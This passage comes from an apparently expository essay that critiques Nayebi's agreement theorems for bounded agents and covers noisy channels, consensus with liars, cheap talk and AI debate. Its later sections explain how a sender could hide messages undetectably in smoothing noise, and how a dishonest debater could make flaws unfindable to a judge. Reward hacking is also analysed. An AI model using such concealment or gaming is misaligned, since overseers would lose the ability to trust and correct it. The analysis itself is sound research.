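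| Two agents with a shared prior, ε = δ = ρ = 1/2, α = 0.01 | Messages allowed | Calls or samples |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, first preprint | 2,048 | 10^(26 billion) |
| Nayebi, AAAI version | 18,432 | 10^(19 trillion) |
| Aaronson's formula, sampling only before the conversation | 16 | 10^12,500 |
| Same noise, sampling after each message | 16 | 41 million |

The slowdown therefore comes from how the agents compute, particularly from having to guess the messages in advance. Removing the noise would make matters worse, because the agents would face the threshold problem again.

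The AAAI version says that limited computation can slow agreement exponentially, but a later passage is less careful about the cause and says that "even mild triangular noise" can do so too. Noise that honest senders add openly is also a poor model of a sender who hides what it means.

The difference in speed between people and AI systems starts to matter at 41 million samples, when each agent would have to draw and evaluate about 20 million states. A person who took a minute over each would need 39 years without a break, while an AI system that handled a thousand a second would finish in under six hours. A practical protocol would have to give most of the sampling to the AI system. The person would then have to trust the AI system to draw and score the samples, and the theorem doesn't cover that trust.

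### Algorithms as certificates

Nayebi responds to concerns about practicality by calling the algorithms "achievability certificates", which are meant to prove that agreement is possible, not to be run. On this view, the figure of 10^(19 trillion) is not an objection.

But an upper bound can't show that agreement is slow. Nayebi nevertheless takes the bound's main lesson to be that limited computation can slow agreement severely, and uses the enormous figure to illustrate the power of unbounded Bayesians. Nayebi also writes that real agents can "degrade gracefully rather than catastrophically", which an exponential upper bound doesn't establish either.

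A certificate also needs a sound proof. For two agents who share a prior, Aaronson's proof is sound apart from the gaps described earlier, which seem repairable. For agents with different priors, the proof depends on the search stage, so the faulty bound on surprises and the partitions that noise no longer splits are more serious problems than the size of the number. The claim in the theorem's title, "Bounded Agents Eventually Agree", also holds only under the earlier condition that the agents would agree after pooling all their information. Agents who disagree about the two coins that nobody has seen would still disagree after pooling, so no amount of computation would settle their disagreement.

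### Rare states and reward hacking

Nayebi gives one lower bound on computation, in a needle-in-a-haystack proposition about states too rare for sampling to find. If a state has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 independent draws miss it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million draws.

In the proof in Nayebi's revised preprint, f is 1 in a single rare state and 0 everywhere else. Alice gives this state a probability of 0 and Bob gives it ν/2, where ν is their prior distance. Bob's estimate of f should therefore be ν/2, but if none of his samples is the rare state, he will estimate 0. To have a 75% chance of avoiding this, he needs at least 3/(2ν) samples. Nayebi then sets ν to about e^(−D), which makes the number of samples exponential in the number of states.

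This exponential growth comes from the choice of ν, not from the size of the state space. With 1,000 states, e^(−D) is about 10^(−434). If the states were equally likely, 3,000 draws would give a 95% chance of seeing any given one. A state with probability 10^(−434) would be just as hard to find by sampling if there were only three states. Bob can also evaluate f on any state, so he could find the one where f is 1 by checking all 1,000. He would need samples only to learn how probable that state is.

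The proof also makes the required accuracy depend on the rare state, by setting ε to ν/8. If Bob gives the state a probability of one in a million, the agents have to agree to within one part in four million. With ε = 0.1, they could ignore the state, because it changes Bob's estimate by only a millionth. If Bob's samples miss the state, his estimate is 0, the same as Alice's. The proof counts this as a failure because his estimate is wrong, but the agents agree, and finding the state would make them disagree. The result is therefore a lower bound on the work of estimating f accurately, not of reaching agreement.

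The AAAI version concludes from this proposition that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The revised preprint has the same proposition but doesn't include reward hacking among its lessons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward hacking occurs when a model maximizes a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what its designers want, while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. For example, a model might write longer answers because raters tend to score them higher, even when the extra text is useless.

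Nayebi's proposition contains no proxy reward. Both agents evaluate the same f without error, and nothing in the model chooses actions or learns from rewards. An unseen state would lead to reward hacking only if the reward in that state were wrong, the system could bring the state about, and its training led it to do so. None of these follows from a shortage of samples. If the system learns only from the same 100,000 cases, it will usually not have met the state either, so training can't have directly rewarded it for exploiting that state. It might still exploit the state by generalizing from other cases.

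Optimization can also make the danger greater than the sampling argument suggests, because the proposition assumes a fixed distribution, while the chance of missing a state depends on how the system acts. A state that occurs once in a million cases under ordinary behavior may become common when the system learns that reaching it earns a high reward. Evaluators who sampled the system's earlier behavior would then have a poor idea of what it does now.

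Other work includes these missing parts and so comes closer to a claim of inevitability. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) compares a proxy reward with the true reward across the policies, or ways of behaving, that a system could adopt. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. When every policy is allowed, this is possible for all but trivial pairs of reward functions. The result proves that an opportunity for hacking exists, but not that a particular training process will find it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting gaps in its evaluation, and argues that its persistence across generations of models points to a structural cause. Finite sampling can explain why such gaps exist, but explaining why an agent would exploit them also requires an account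 of its incentives.

Nayebi adds that even agents with unlimited computing power can't avoid reward hacking if they exchange finitely many bits and revise their beliefs smoothly. This claim relies on the communication bound that contains Dν. That bound doesn't include a proxy reward either and, as discussed earlier, applies only to agents who must agree through the ratios of their beliefs.

### Proposed remedies

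Nayebi recommends that developers give AI systems fewer objectives, delegate some of the choices, or introduce objectives gradually. In a separate paper, Nayebi proposes a small set of values for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Having fewer objectives reduces the time bound, since the number of objectives, M, appears in its exponents, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare states, which can arise even with a single question.

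Given the sampling argument, the most direct remedy is to concentrate on "safety-critical slices", the parts of the state space where mistakes would do the most harm. Nayebi suggests searching these slices with adversarial sampling, which deliberately looks for failures, and setting a separate ε and δ for each slice. Suppose a one-in-a-million state belongs to a slice that makes up a thousandth of all cases. Within the slice, its probability is one in a thousand, so 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it. At a minute per case, a person could review them in 50 hours, whereas the three million draws needed from the whole space would take nearly six years without a break.

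This only works if the evaluators know which slice to examine and can generate cases from it. A hazard that nobody has thought of may lie outside every slice, so the original coverage problem remains for such hazards. The approach also can't certify that a system is safe everywhere, and Nayebi doesn't claim it can.

Nayebi's revised preprint further emphasizes distributions with a simple structure, in which each fact depends directly on only a few others. A state described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible values, but if each fact depends only on the one before it, 199 probabilities describe the entire prior. Agents who know these probabilities can calculate with them instead of relying on samples from the prior. Suppose a dangerous state requires 20 particular facts to hold, and each has a probability of 1/2 given the one before. The agents can multiply the 20 probabilities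 to find that the state has a probability of about one in a million.

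## Messages that are corrupted, late or false

All the protocols so far assume that Bob receives exactly what Alice sent. Smoothing noise fits this assumption, because Alice adds it before sending. A real channel can change, lose or delay a message, and some agents may send false values. Agents can protect themselves against these faults without knowing why they happen, but they can guarantee less as the faults get worse.

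A single wrong bit can make a Bayesian agent permanently rule out the true state. In the earlier example of the smoothed protocol, Alice sends 1,001/2,048, or about 0.49. If the channel flips the bit worth 1,024/2,048, Bob receives about 0.99. Smoothing noise could never move a message that far, so he gives zero weight to every state in which Alice's estimate was near 0.49, including the true one. Bob updates on later messages by multiplying these weights, so the true state's weight stays at zero whatever Alice sends next.

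*Coding for Interactive Communication* (Gelles, 2015) compares the effect of a corrupted message to a game of chess by telephone. One player mishears a single move, and many moves later the other announces a victory that makes no sense on the first player's board.

### Protecting each message or the whole conversation

If the channel flips bits at random, the agents can send each bit several times and go by the majority. Suppose the channel flips each bit with probability 10%, and the conversation takes 24,000 bits, the limit for the smoothed protocol at ε = δ = 0.1. Sending every bit 25 times raises the total to 600,000 bits and leaves about a 0.4% chance of even one mistake in the whole conversation. The number of copies has to grow with the logarithm of the conversation's length, because a longer conversation has more bits that could go wrong.

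Repetition works badly when the errors are concentrated. Flipping 13 of a bit's 25 copies changes the bit, and 13 is only about 0.002% of the 600,000 bits. A better code for each message doesn't help much. Braverman and Rao, in *Towards Coding for Maximum Errors in Interactive Communication*, point out that errors in a fraction 1/(2R) of the transmission can defeat any scheme that codes R messages separately, because the errors can all fall on the shortest message. For 2,000 messages, this fraction is 0.025%.

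Researchers usually study the worst case, in which an adversary knows the protocol and both agents' information and can place errors anywhere, up to a fixed fraction of the communication. A protocol that works against this adversary also works against any accidental pattern with the same number of errors.

The agents could avoid the problem by each sending everything they know in one long message, which ordinary error-correcting codes protect well. But that could take far more communication. Gelles notes that a complete chess strategy would have to give a move for more than 10⁴⁰ positions, while an average game takes about a hundred moves.

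In the 1990s, Leonard Schulman found a better solution, now called interactive coding, which protects the conversation as a whole. It turns any conversation of T bits into one of order T symbols, and Schulman's 1996 version worked even if an adversary corrupted up to 1/240 of those symbols.

Gelles describes a simple scheme of this kind, in which agents go back when they notice an error. On every turn, each agent sends the next symbol of the conversation, the length of its transcript so far, and a short hash of that transcript, which will almost certainly differ if the transcripts do. If the lengths and hashes match, they keep the new symbol. If not, the agent with the longer transcript deletes its last symbol, or both do if the lengths are equal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have ten symbols, but their transcripts differ from the ninth onward. Two turns without errors take them back to eight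 symbols, and a third adds the correct ninth.

To measure progress, take three times the length of the part that both agents have right and subtract the lengths of their two transcripts. A turn without errors raises this number by at least 1, and a corrupted turn lowers it by at most 3. Over n turns, the agents send 2n symbols. If errors hit a fraction f of these, they affect at most 2fn turns, so the total progress is at least

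(1 − 2f)n − 3 × 2fn = (1 − 8f)n.

The agents therefore finish if f is below 1/8 and they continue long enough. Hash collisions can also mislead them, but are too rare to matter.

The symbols in this scheme have to get larger as the conversation gets longer. Brakerski and Kalai, in *Efficient Interactive Coding Against Adversarial Noise*, use a similar method with ordinary bits. They divide a conversation of N bits into chunks of about log N bits and protect each chunk, together with its hash check, with a code that takes exponential time in the length of the chunk. Because the chunks are so short, this time is only polynomial in N. Their scheme was the first efficient one for adversarial errors, and it tolerates an error rate of almost 1/32.

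### Tree codes

Schulman's 1996 scheme used a tree code, in which each symbol depends on everything the sender has said so far. The code has distance α if the encodings of any two histories that split ℓ symbols ago differ in at least αℓ of the symbols sent since then. The receiver chooses the history whose encoding is closest to the symbols received.

Suppose α is 0.9 and Bob's version of what Alice said has been wrong for the last ten symbols. The encodings of the true and false histories differ in at least nine of those symbols, so he will prefer the false history only if the channel corrupted at least five of them. As more symbols arrive intact, he discovers the mistake without a separate check.

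Schulman proved that good tree codes exist, but for thirty years nobody could efficiently construct one with both a fixed alphabet and a fixed distance, until Dittmer and Ostrovsky did in *Explicit O(1) Tree Code* (2026). Their encoder runs in time proportional to the number of bits. It groups the bits into packets and gives each packet a check. To compute the check, it divides each earlier packet by how long ago it was sent and adds the results, all modulo a prime. Such a sum with k nonzero terms can be zero at no more than k − 1 later times, so two different histories can't keep producing the same checks. The encoder also shifts the terms relative to one another to handle histories whose differences are thinly spread.

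They give no procedure for decoding, and the distance they prove is at most 1/96, although they did not try to optimize it. In Braverman and Rao's analysis, a code with distance α protects against an error rate of about α/4, which here is less than 0.3%. The new code may matter most for random errors. Gelles explains that efficient decoding was already possible for these, but an efficient construction was missing. For adversarial errors, researchers already had efficient schemes that do not need one.

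### How much corruption is too much

Braverman and Rao raised the tolerable error rate from 1/240 to almost 1/4 for symbols from a large alphabet, and to almost 1/8 for bits. They also showed that 1/4 is the limit if the agents take turns in a fixed order.

Gelles gives a short proof that corrupting a quarter of the symbols can be enough to make communication fail. Suppose Alice sends no more than half of the symbols and Bob has to learn whether her input is 0 or 1. If her input is 0, the channel replaces the first half of her symbols with those she would have sent for 1. If her input is 1, the channel replaces the second half with those Bob would have received if it were 0. Bob receives the same symbols either way, so he can't tell which input she has. The channel has corrupted half of what Alice sent, which is at most a quarter of the total.

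When two parties exchange bits, a protocol can tolerate errors in at most 1/6 of them. *The Optimal Error Resilience of Interactive Communication Over Binary Channels* (2021) showed that a protocol can approach this limit, but doing so could require exponentially more communication than would be needed without errors. Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient Interactive Coding Achieving Optimal Error Resilience Over the Binary Channel*, reduced the increase to a constant factor and made the computation efficient.

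In their protocol, Alice sends her guess at the transcript so far, and Bob replies with a correction, such as "add 0", "add 1" or "delete the last step". Bob encodes his replies using codes modelled on the four words 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these words differ in two of their three bits, so the channel must flip a third of a reply's bits to make it ambiguous. If Bob sends half of all the bits, this is a sixth of the total.

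| Type of corruption | Largest fraction the agents can withstand |
|---|---|
| Flipped bits | 1/6 |
| Changed symbols from a large alphabet | 1/4 |
| Erasures, where the receiver sees that a bit or symbol is missing | 1/2 |
| Changed symbols, if the agents share a secret random string | 1/2 |
| Flipped bits in a network of n agents | Of order 1/n |

The limits for two agents assume a fixed speaking order. A secret random string helps because the agents can use it to recognize most changed symbols, which then count only as erasures. If the channel can change half of all symbols, it can replace everything one of the agents sends. Hoza and Schulman (2014) explain in *The Adversarial Noise Threshold for Distributed Protocols* that in a network of n agents, an error rate of order 1/n is enough to cut one agent off from the others. They also show how to reach this limit, up to a constant factor.

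Most schemes work only if the maximum fraction of the transmission that may be corrupt is known in advance. *Interactive Coding with Unbounded Noise* (2024) gives a scheme that withstands any finite number of flipped bits, even when that number is unknown, with an exponentially small chance of failure.

Interactive coding lets both agents recover the transcript they would have had without errors, so the earlier results on agreement still hold, with a constant factor more communication. For bounded agents, computation is a greater concern than communication. Gelles counts a scheme as efficient if the coding itself is efficient, and treats the original protocol as a black box. But a bounded agent may need a sampling tree or millions of samples to work out its next message, and errors may make it work out replies to messages that nobody sent. When it goes back to an earlier point to correct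 an error, it must also restore the weights it gave to each state at that point, so it has to store them or compute them again. *Interactive Coding with Small Memory and Improved Rate* (2024) reduces the memory that the coding needs, but the agents must still be able to carry out the original protocol.

Agents can also nearly agree without coding if the channel changes their estimates only slightly. Pawlowitsch and colleagues consider two agents who keep announcing their estimates of f over a channel that adds noise with a standard deviation of at most σ. In the long run, the mean squared gap between their estimates is at most 2σ times the standard deviation of f. If f lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the root-mean-square gap is at most √σ. For example, if σ is one percentage point (0.01), the root-mean-square gap is at most ten points.

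If the noise is independent each time and averages to zero, the agents should do much better than this bound. Once their estimates settle, each can average many of the other's announcements until the noise cancels. The bound is more useful for noise that doesn't cancel, such as a line that adds the same unknown amount to every message. Pawlowitsch and colleagues' result covers both cases because it assumes only that the noise has limited variance.

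### Lost messages and common p-belief

Suppose the line between Alice and Bob loses 1% of messages and delivers the rest intact. Alice sends her estimate and Bob receives it. She doesn't know that he has it, so he sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, she knows that he has her estimate, but he doesn't know that she knows. Another acknowledgement would add one more level of knowledge and leave the next one missing.

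Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of acknowledgements can complete the series. Suppose k messages have arrived. The sender of the last one can't tell whether it arrived or was lost. If it was lost, only k − 1 arrived, and the sender of message k − 1 can't rule out that only k − 2 did, and so on down to zero. These states form a chain in which one of the agents can't distinguish each state from the next, as in Aumann's test for common knowledge. Whatever is common knowledge after a successful exchange must therefore also hold if no message arrived, so the exchange can't make Alice's estimate common knowledge.

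Aumann's theorem then no longer guarantees that the agents' estimates are equal. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) found how far apart the estimates can be by replacing knowledge with belief with probability at least p. An event E is evident p-belief if, whenever it happens, every agent gives it a probability of at least p. An event C is common p-belief if some evident p-belief event E has happened and, whenever E happens, every agent also gives C a probability of at least p.

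Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents' estimates of an event's probability are common p-belief, the estimates differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996) halved this bound to 1 − p in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*. For p = 0.99, the bound falls from two percentage points to one.

Neeman's proof is close to Aumann's. Let S be the set of states in which Alice gives the evident event a probability of at least p, and let T be the same set for Bob. Her estimate is the same number r throughout S, so r is also the probability of the event they are estimating, averaged over S. At least a fraction p of S lies in T as well. Write m for the event's probability in the overlap. The rest of S makes up at most 1 − p of it, and the event's probability there could be anything from 0 to 1. This gives

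pm ≤ r ≤ pm + (1 − p).

Bob's estimate satisfies the same inequality, because at least a fraction p of T lies in S. Both estimates are therefore in an interval of length 1 − p.

An example of Neeman's shows that the limit can't be lower. For p = 0.9, it has three states with probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Alice can tell only whether the state is 3, and Bob can tell only whether it is 1. They both estimate the probability that the state is 1 or 2. When the true state is 2, Alice's estimate is 1 and Bob's is 0.9. Each gives state 2 a probability of 0.9, so it is common 0.9-belief that they hold these estimates, which differ by 1 − p.

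Pawlowitsch and colleagues use a different measure of near-common knowledge. Converted to these terms, it gives a weaker limit of 3(1 − p), at least for p above 5/6, but it also covers continuous quantities and cases where the agents know only the range in which each estimate lies.

A single message can establish a high level of common belief. Alice sends her estimate once over a line that loses 1% of messages, and Bob doesn't reply. If the message arrives, its arrival is common 0.99-belief, because Bob is certain of it and Alice gives it a probability of 99%.

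Automatic acknowledgements make this worse. Suppose each agent acknowledges every message, including acknowledgements, until one gets lost. If Alice hears nothing after her first message, either the message was lost, with probability 1%, or Bob's reply was, with probability 0.99%. She therefore gives her message a slightly less than half chance of having arrived. Whoever stops receiving replies later faces the same uncertainty about their own last message. This uncertainty affects every step of the chain, so the arrival of the first message is not common p-belief for any p above about one half, however many acknowledgements get through. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), which has this structure, players can fail to coordinate even after many messages.

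Lost messages are a less serious problem for agents who only want their estimates to be close. Aaronson's (ε,δ)-agreement doesn't require them to be certain that they agree. Alice can resend each message until Bob confirms it, and the protocol then continues as before. They still can't establish common knowledge that they have finished, which matters if they have to act at the same moment and acting alone would be harmful.

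### Late messages

Alice can resend a lost message only if she can tell it is missing. If every reply must come within a minute and none does, she knows that something has gone wrong. Without such a limit, she can't tell whether Bob has stopped or is just slow. This problem is realistic for bounded agents, since a person may need years to draw samples that an AI system can draw in hours.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision when even one agent may crash. In their model, each agent starts with 0 or 1, and all agents that keep running must eventually settle on the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out always choosing 0. Every message eventually arrives intact.

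The proof first shows that at least one starting position leaves either outcome possible. In the usual version of the problem, the agents must decide 0 if they all start with 0, and 1 if they all start with 1. If every starting position allowed only one outcome, then changing the agents' values from 0 to 1 one at a time would have to switch the outcome at some point, because of a change in a single agent's value. But that agent might crash before sending anything. The others couldn't then tell the two positions apart, so they would make the same decision in both, which contradicts the switch.

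The rest of the proof shows that delays can keep the outcome open. Suppose that delivering a certain message would always settle the outcome, whatever happened before it. There would then be another message whose arrival just beforehand switched the outcome from 0 to 1. If the two messages go to different agents, the agents end up in the same states whichever message arrives first, so the order can't affect the outcome. If they go to the same agent, suppose that agent pauses. The others can't tell whether it has crashed and must decide without it, but their decision can't match both outcomes. So the channel can always deliver the message in a way that leaves the outcome open, and by repeating this, it can deliver every message without the agents ever deciding.

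Agents fail to decide only under a very unlucky sequence of delays, so the theorem doesn't imply that real agents will usually fail. Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983 that agents who flip coins can reach a decision with probability 1. Time limits also help if messages eventually start to arrive within them.

Agents that need only approximate agreement don't need coin flips. The impossibility proof relies on the outcome jumping from 0 to 1 when one agent's value changes. If the agents' final values may differ slightly, the outcome can instead move from 0 to 1 in small steps.

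Suppose three agents hold 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and one of them may crash. In each round, every agent sends out its value, waits for one other value, and moves to the midpoint between that value and its own. A single crash can't block an agent, because it needs a value from only one of the other two. Any two agents each use two of the same three values, so they share at least one. Their midpoints therefore differ by at most half the distance between the values they don't share. The spread falls from 0.7 to at most 0.35 after one round, and to less than 0.09 after three.

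### False messages and trimming

An agent that lies can do more damage than one that crashes, because it can tell different agents different things. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues allowed for such agents and required the honest agents' final values to be within ε of one another and between the lowest and highest of the honest agents' starting values.

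Their method relies on trimming. Suppose there are n agents, of whom at most t are liars, and messages arrive within a known time. A simple version of a round goes as follows:

1. Every agent sends its current value to all the others.
2. Each agent sorts the n values it now has, including its own. If a value is missing, it fills in an arbitrary one.
3. It drops the t lowest and the t highest.
4. It takes the average of the rest as its new value.

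For example, three honest agents hold 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A fourth agent lies, sending 0 to some of them and 1 to others.

| Value from the liar | Values in order | Values left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.65 |

The spread among the honest agents falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With four agents and one liar, the spread at least halves in every round, whatever the liar sends. The middle honest value always remains after trimming, along with one other value within the honest range, so two agents' averages can differ by at most half that range. After three rounds the honest agents are within 0.1 of one another, and after ten they are within 0.001.

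Trimming needs n to be at least 3t + 1, so tolerating one liar takes at least four agents. Suppose there are only three, and the two honest ones hold 0 and 1. The liar sends 0 to the agent that holds 0 and 1 to the agent that holds 1. After trimming, each honest agent is left with the value it already had, so their values never get any closer. Other algorithms can't get around this limit unless the agents can sign their messages. Signatures would let the honest agents compare what the liar sent them and prove that it contradicted itself.

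If messages can take any length of time, an agent can wait for only n − t values, since the liars may never send theirs. The t missing values may come from honest agents that are slow, so the agent can lack honest values and still use false ones. In the example with four agents, the agent with 0.2 might hear 0.4 and the liar's 0, and would keep 0.2 after trimming. The agent with 0.9 might hear 0.4 and the liar's 1, and would keep 0.9, so the spread would stay at 0.7.

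Dolev and colleagues' algorithm for this case needs at least 5t + 1 agents to tolerate t liars. With six agents and one liar, each agent waits for five values, including its own, and keeps three after trimming. Any two honest agents share at least one of these three values, so averaging reduces the spread by at least a third in every round. In 2004, Ittai Abraham, Yonatan Amit and Danny Dolev lowered the requirement to 3t + 1 by adding messages that prevent a liar from giving different agents different values.

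Trimming takes very little computation. An agent needs an initial estimate of its own, and then only has to sort and average a few numbers. It doesn't need to know anyone's prior or partition, or build a sampling tree, and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). However, trimming can't protect a person talking to a single AI system, because two agents are too few. Adding more copies of the same system may not help, because the condition limits the total number of liars, and a fault that the copies share could make all of them send false values.

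### Agreement without pooled evidence

Trimming takes little computation because it ignores why the agents hold their values. Suppose three honest agents start with a prior probability of 1/2 for some event, and each then sees independent evidence that raises it to 0.8. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so all three together raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. Ideal Bayesians who knew how the evidence arose could work this out from one another's estimates. With trimming, the three agents agree on 0.8 immediately and stay there. Their final values always stay within the range of their starting values, even when the combined evidence supports a value outside it.

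Trimming can also remove the best evidence. Suppose one honest agent has seen that the event happened and reports 1, while the other two honest agents know nothing and report 0.5. If the liar also sends 0.5, every agent has the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They all drop the 1 and settle on 0.5, including the agent that saw the event. The agents can't tell from the values alone whether an extreme report comes from a liar or from the only agent that knows the answer.

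A Bayesian listener could use the report of 1 and still allow for lies. To do so, it would have to estimate the probability that an honest agent would send that report and the probability that a liar would. The second probability depends on what the liar wants the others to believe.

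## Senders who obscure what they mean

Obfuscated intent is a loose term for a sender hiding or blurring its purpose or reasoning. Nayebi models it with Aaronson's smoothing noise, which is meant to capture it "at a very basic level". The noise is small and centred on the sender's true estimate, and the listener knows the shape of its distribution. A sender with something to hide has little reason to meet any of these conditions.

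### Known and unknown bias

Suppose Alice and Bob each measure a quantity whose true value is 0.50. Their instruments are equally precise, but Alice's reads 0.10 too high, so she reports 0.60 and Bob reports 0.50. If they know about the fault, they subtract 0.10 from her reading and agree on 0.50. Otherwise, they treat the readings as equally good evidence and agree on the average, 0.55, which is wrong. Further messages would only repeat that value. If nine out of ten agents had instruments with the same unknown fault, the group would settle on 0.59.

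Alice could also have an accurate instrument and add the 0.10 on purpose. Bob would still end up at 0.55, while Alice, who knows she added it, would stay at 0.50. With ε = 0.1, they would still count as agreeing.

Bob gains only a little from suspecting that Alice's messages are biased. Suppose he can't measure the quantity himself and expects it to be 0.50 and Alice's bias to be zero, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.10. Her messages average 0.70. He can't tell how much of the extra 0.20 is real, so he attributes half of it to bias and estimates 0.60. A thousand more messages would average out any random noise, but he would still learn only the sum of the quantity and the bias. His standard deviation for the quantity falls from 0.10 to about 0.07 and no further, however many messages she sends. If he knew the bias, more messages would bring that standard deviation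 towards zero.

The smoothed protocol does not allow for bias. At ε = 0.1, even a hidden bias of half a percentage point is larger than the noise could produce, so Bob would rule out the true state every time.

Nayebi leaves richer kinds of obfuscation to future work, such as learned steganography, in which a system learns to hide information in ordinary-looking messages. The smoothing noise would be a good place to hide it. An honest sender draws each offset at random from nine values, which gives about three bits of randomness per message. A dishonest sender could use an encrypted secret to choose the offsets, with the same distribution as honest noise. Over 2,000 messages, it could pass about 6,000 hidden bits to an accomplice who had the key. If the key were random and as long as the secret, even the all-powerful referee could not tell these messages from honest ones.

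### When the sender cares what the listener does

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no resources to send and that nobody can verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Alice knows a number θ, which Bob considers equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She sends him a message, and he then chooses a number a. Bob wants a to equal θ, and his loss is (a − θ)². Alice wants a to equal θ + b, and her loss is (a − θ − b)². Both know b, which is 0.1 in this example.

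Bob knows the bias exactly, but he can't just subtract it as he could with a faulty instrument, because Alice would adjust what she says. If he took 0.1 off whatever she said, she would add 0.2 to get the choice she wanted. He would then have reason to subtract 0.2, and she would add 0.3.

She can still be believed if her messages are vague enough. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its own behavior. They proved that in every equilibrium, Alice in effect reports only which of several intervals contains θ, and Bob chooses the midpoint of that interval. Suppose that two neighbouring intervals, with lengths L and L′, meet at t. Bob chooses t − L/2 after the lower message and t + L′/2 after the higher one. If θ is exactly t, Alice must find both choices equally good, since otherwise she would also want to send the better message when θ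 was slightly on the other side of t. Her ideal choice, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between his two choices:

t + b = t + (L′ − L)/4, so L′ = L + 4b.

With b = 0.1, each interval is 0.4 longer than the one below it. Two intervals fit if the shorter one has length L and L + (L + 0.4) = 1, which gives L = 0.3. Three intervals don't fit, because their total length would be more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. So Alice has at most two informative messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and Bob responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When θ is 0.3, she would like him to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses.

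Alice knows θ, so an honest message would bring them into complete agreement. But with these two messages, Bob's estimate is within 0.1 of hers only 40% of the time, compared with 20% if she said nothing. Even a tiny conflict of interest makes messages much less precise. When the conflict, b, is 0.01, Alice's messages can distinguish seven intervals, but the highest covers 26% of the range. Once b reaches 0.25, Bob has no reason to believe anything she tells him.

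Alice is worse off too. At b = 0.1, her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could commit to telling the truth. She can't do that by promising, because a promise is also cheap talk.

In *Noisy Talk* (2007), Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura studied a channel that sometimes replaces Alice's message with a random one. With θ uniform and squared losses, they proved that a little noise can help for almost every level of bias, and that the right amount lets Alice and the receiver do as well as they could with any communication device.

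For b = 0.1, suppose the line turns one message in 126 into "low", whatever Alice sent. She can then use three messages.

| Message | When Alice sends it | Midpoint of the interval | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | θ below 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Middle | θ between 0.04 and 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| High | θ above 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

When Bob hears "low", there is a one-in-six chance the line produced it by mistake, in which case θ averages 0.5. His best choice is therefore 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.10. If θ is 0.04, Alice wants him to choose 0.14, halfway between 0.10 and 0.18, so she has no reason to exaggerate. Without the errors, "low" would get her only 0.02, and she would say "middle" instead.

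Here the noise reduces Bob's average loss only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The improvement is larger when his and Alice's interests conflict more. At b = 0.3, Alice and Bob cannot communicate over a perfect line and his loss is 0.083, but suitable noise reduces it to 0.07. The noise helps by changing what Alice gains from exaggerating, which works only if Bob knows her bias and the error rate.

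### Flaws that nobody can find

A listener can know exactly what a sender wants, understand every message, and still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. Nayebi's source for the idea of obfuscated intent, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), is about this problem. It reports on tests of debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems defend different answers and break their claims into smaller ones, until the dispute depends on a point that a human judge can check. In the tests, people played the debaters.

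Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is far harder. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but being able to tell which one for any X would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

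Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool anyone, because a judge could learn that the honest proof is much easier to check than the dishonest one. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and found no feature that reliably distinguished these from honest arguments. To construct one, a debater finds a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

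Spot checks help little. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 100 random steps finds it only 1% of the time, and an honest argument of the same length would pass the same check. The judge also cannot distrust all long arguments, since honest ones can be long and depend on every step. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small point to side with the honest debater.

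No noise model describes this problem, because the messages can arrive perfectly and the dishonest debater can truthfully say that they don't know where the mistake is. The problem comes from limited computation, since a debater with unlimited computing power would find the mistake and point to it.

Barnes and Christiano had more success against ordinary vagueness, where a debater may make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't adjust its meaning in response. This is practical for AI systems, which can be copied, but not for people.

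### Making the prover find the mistake

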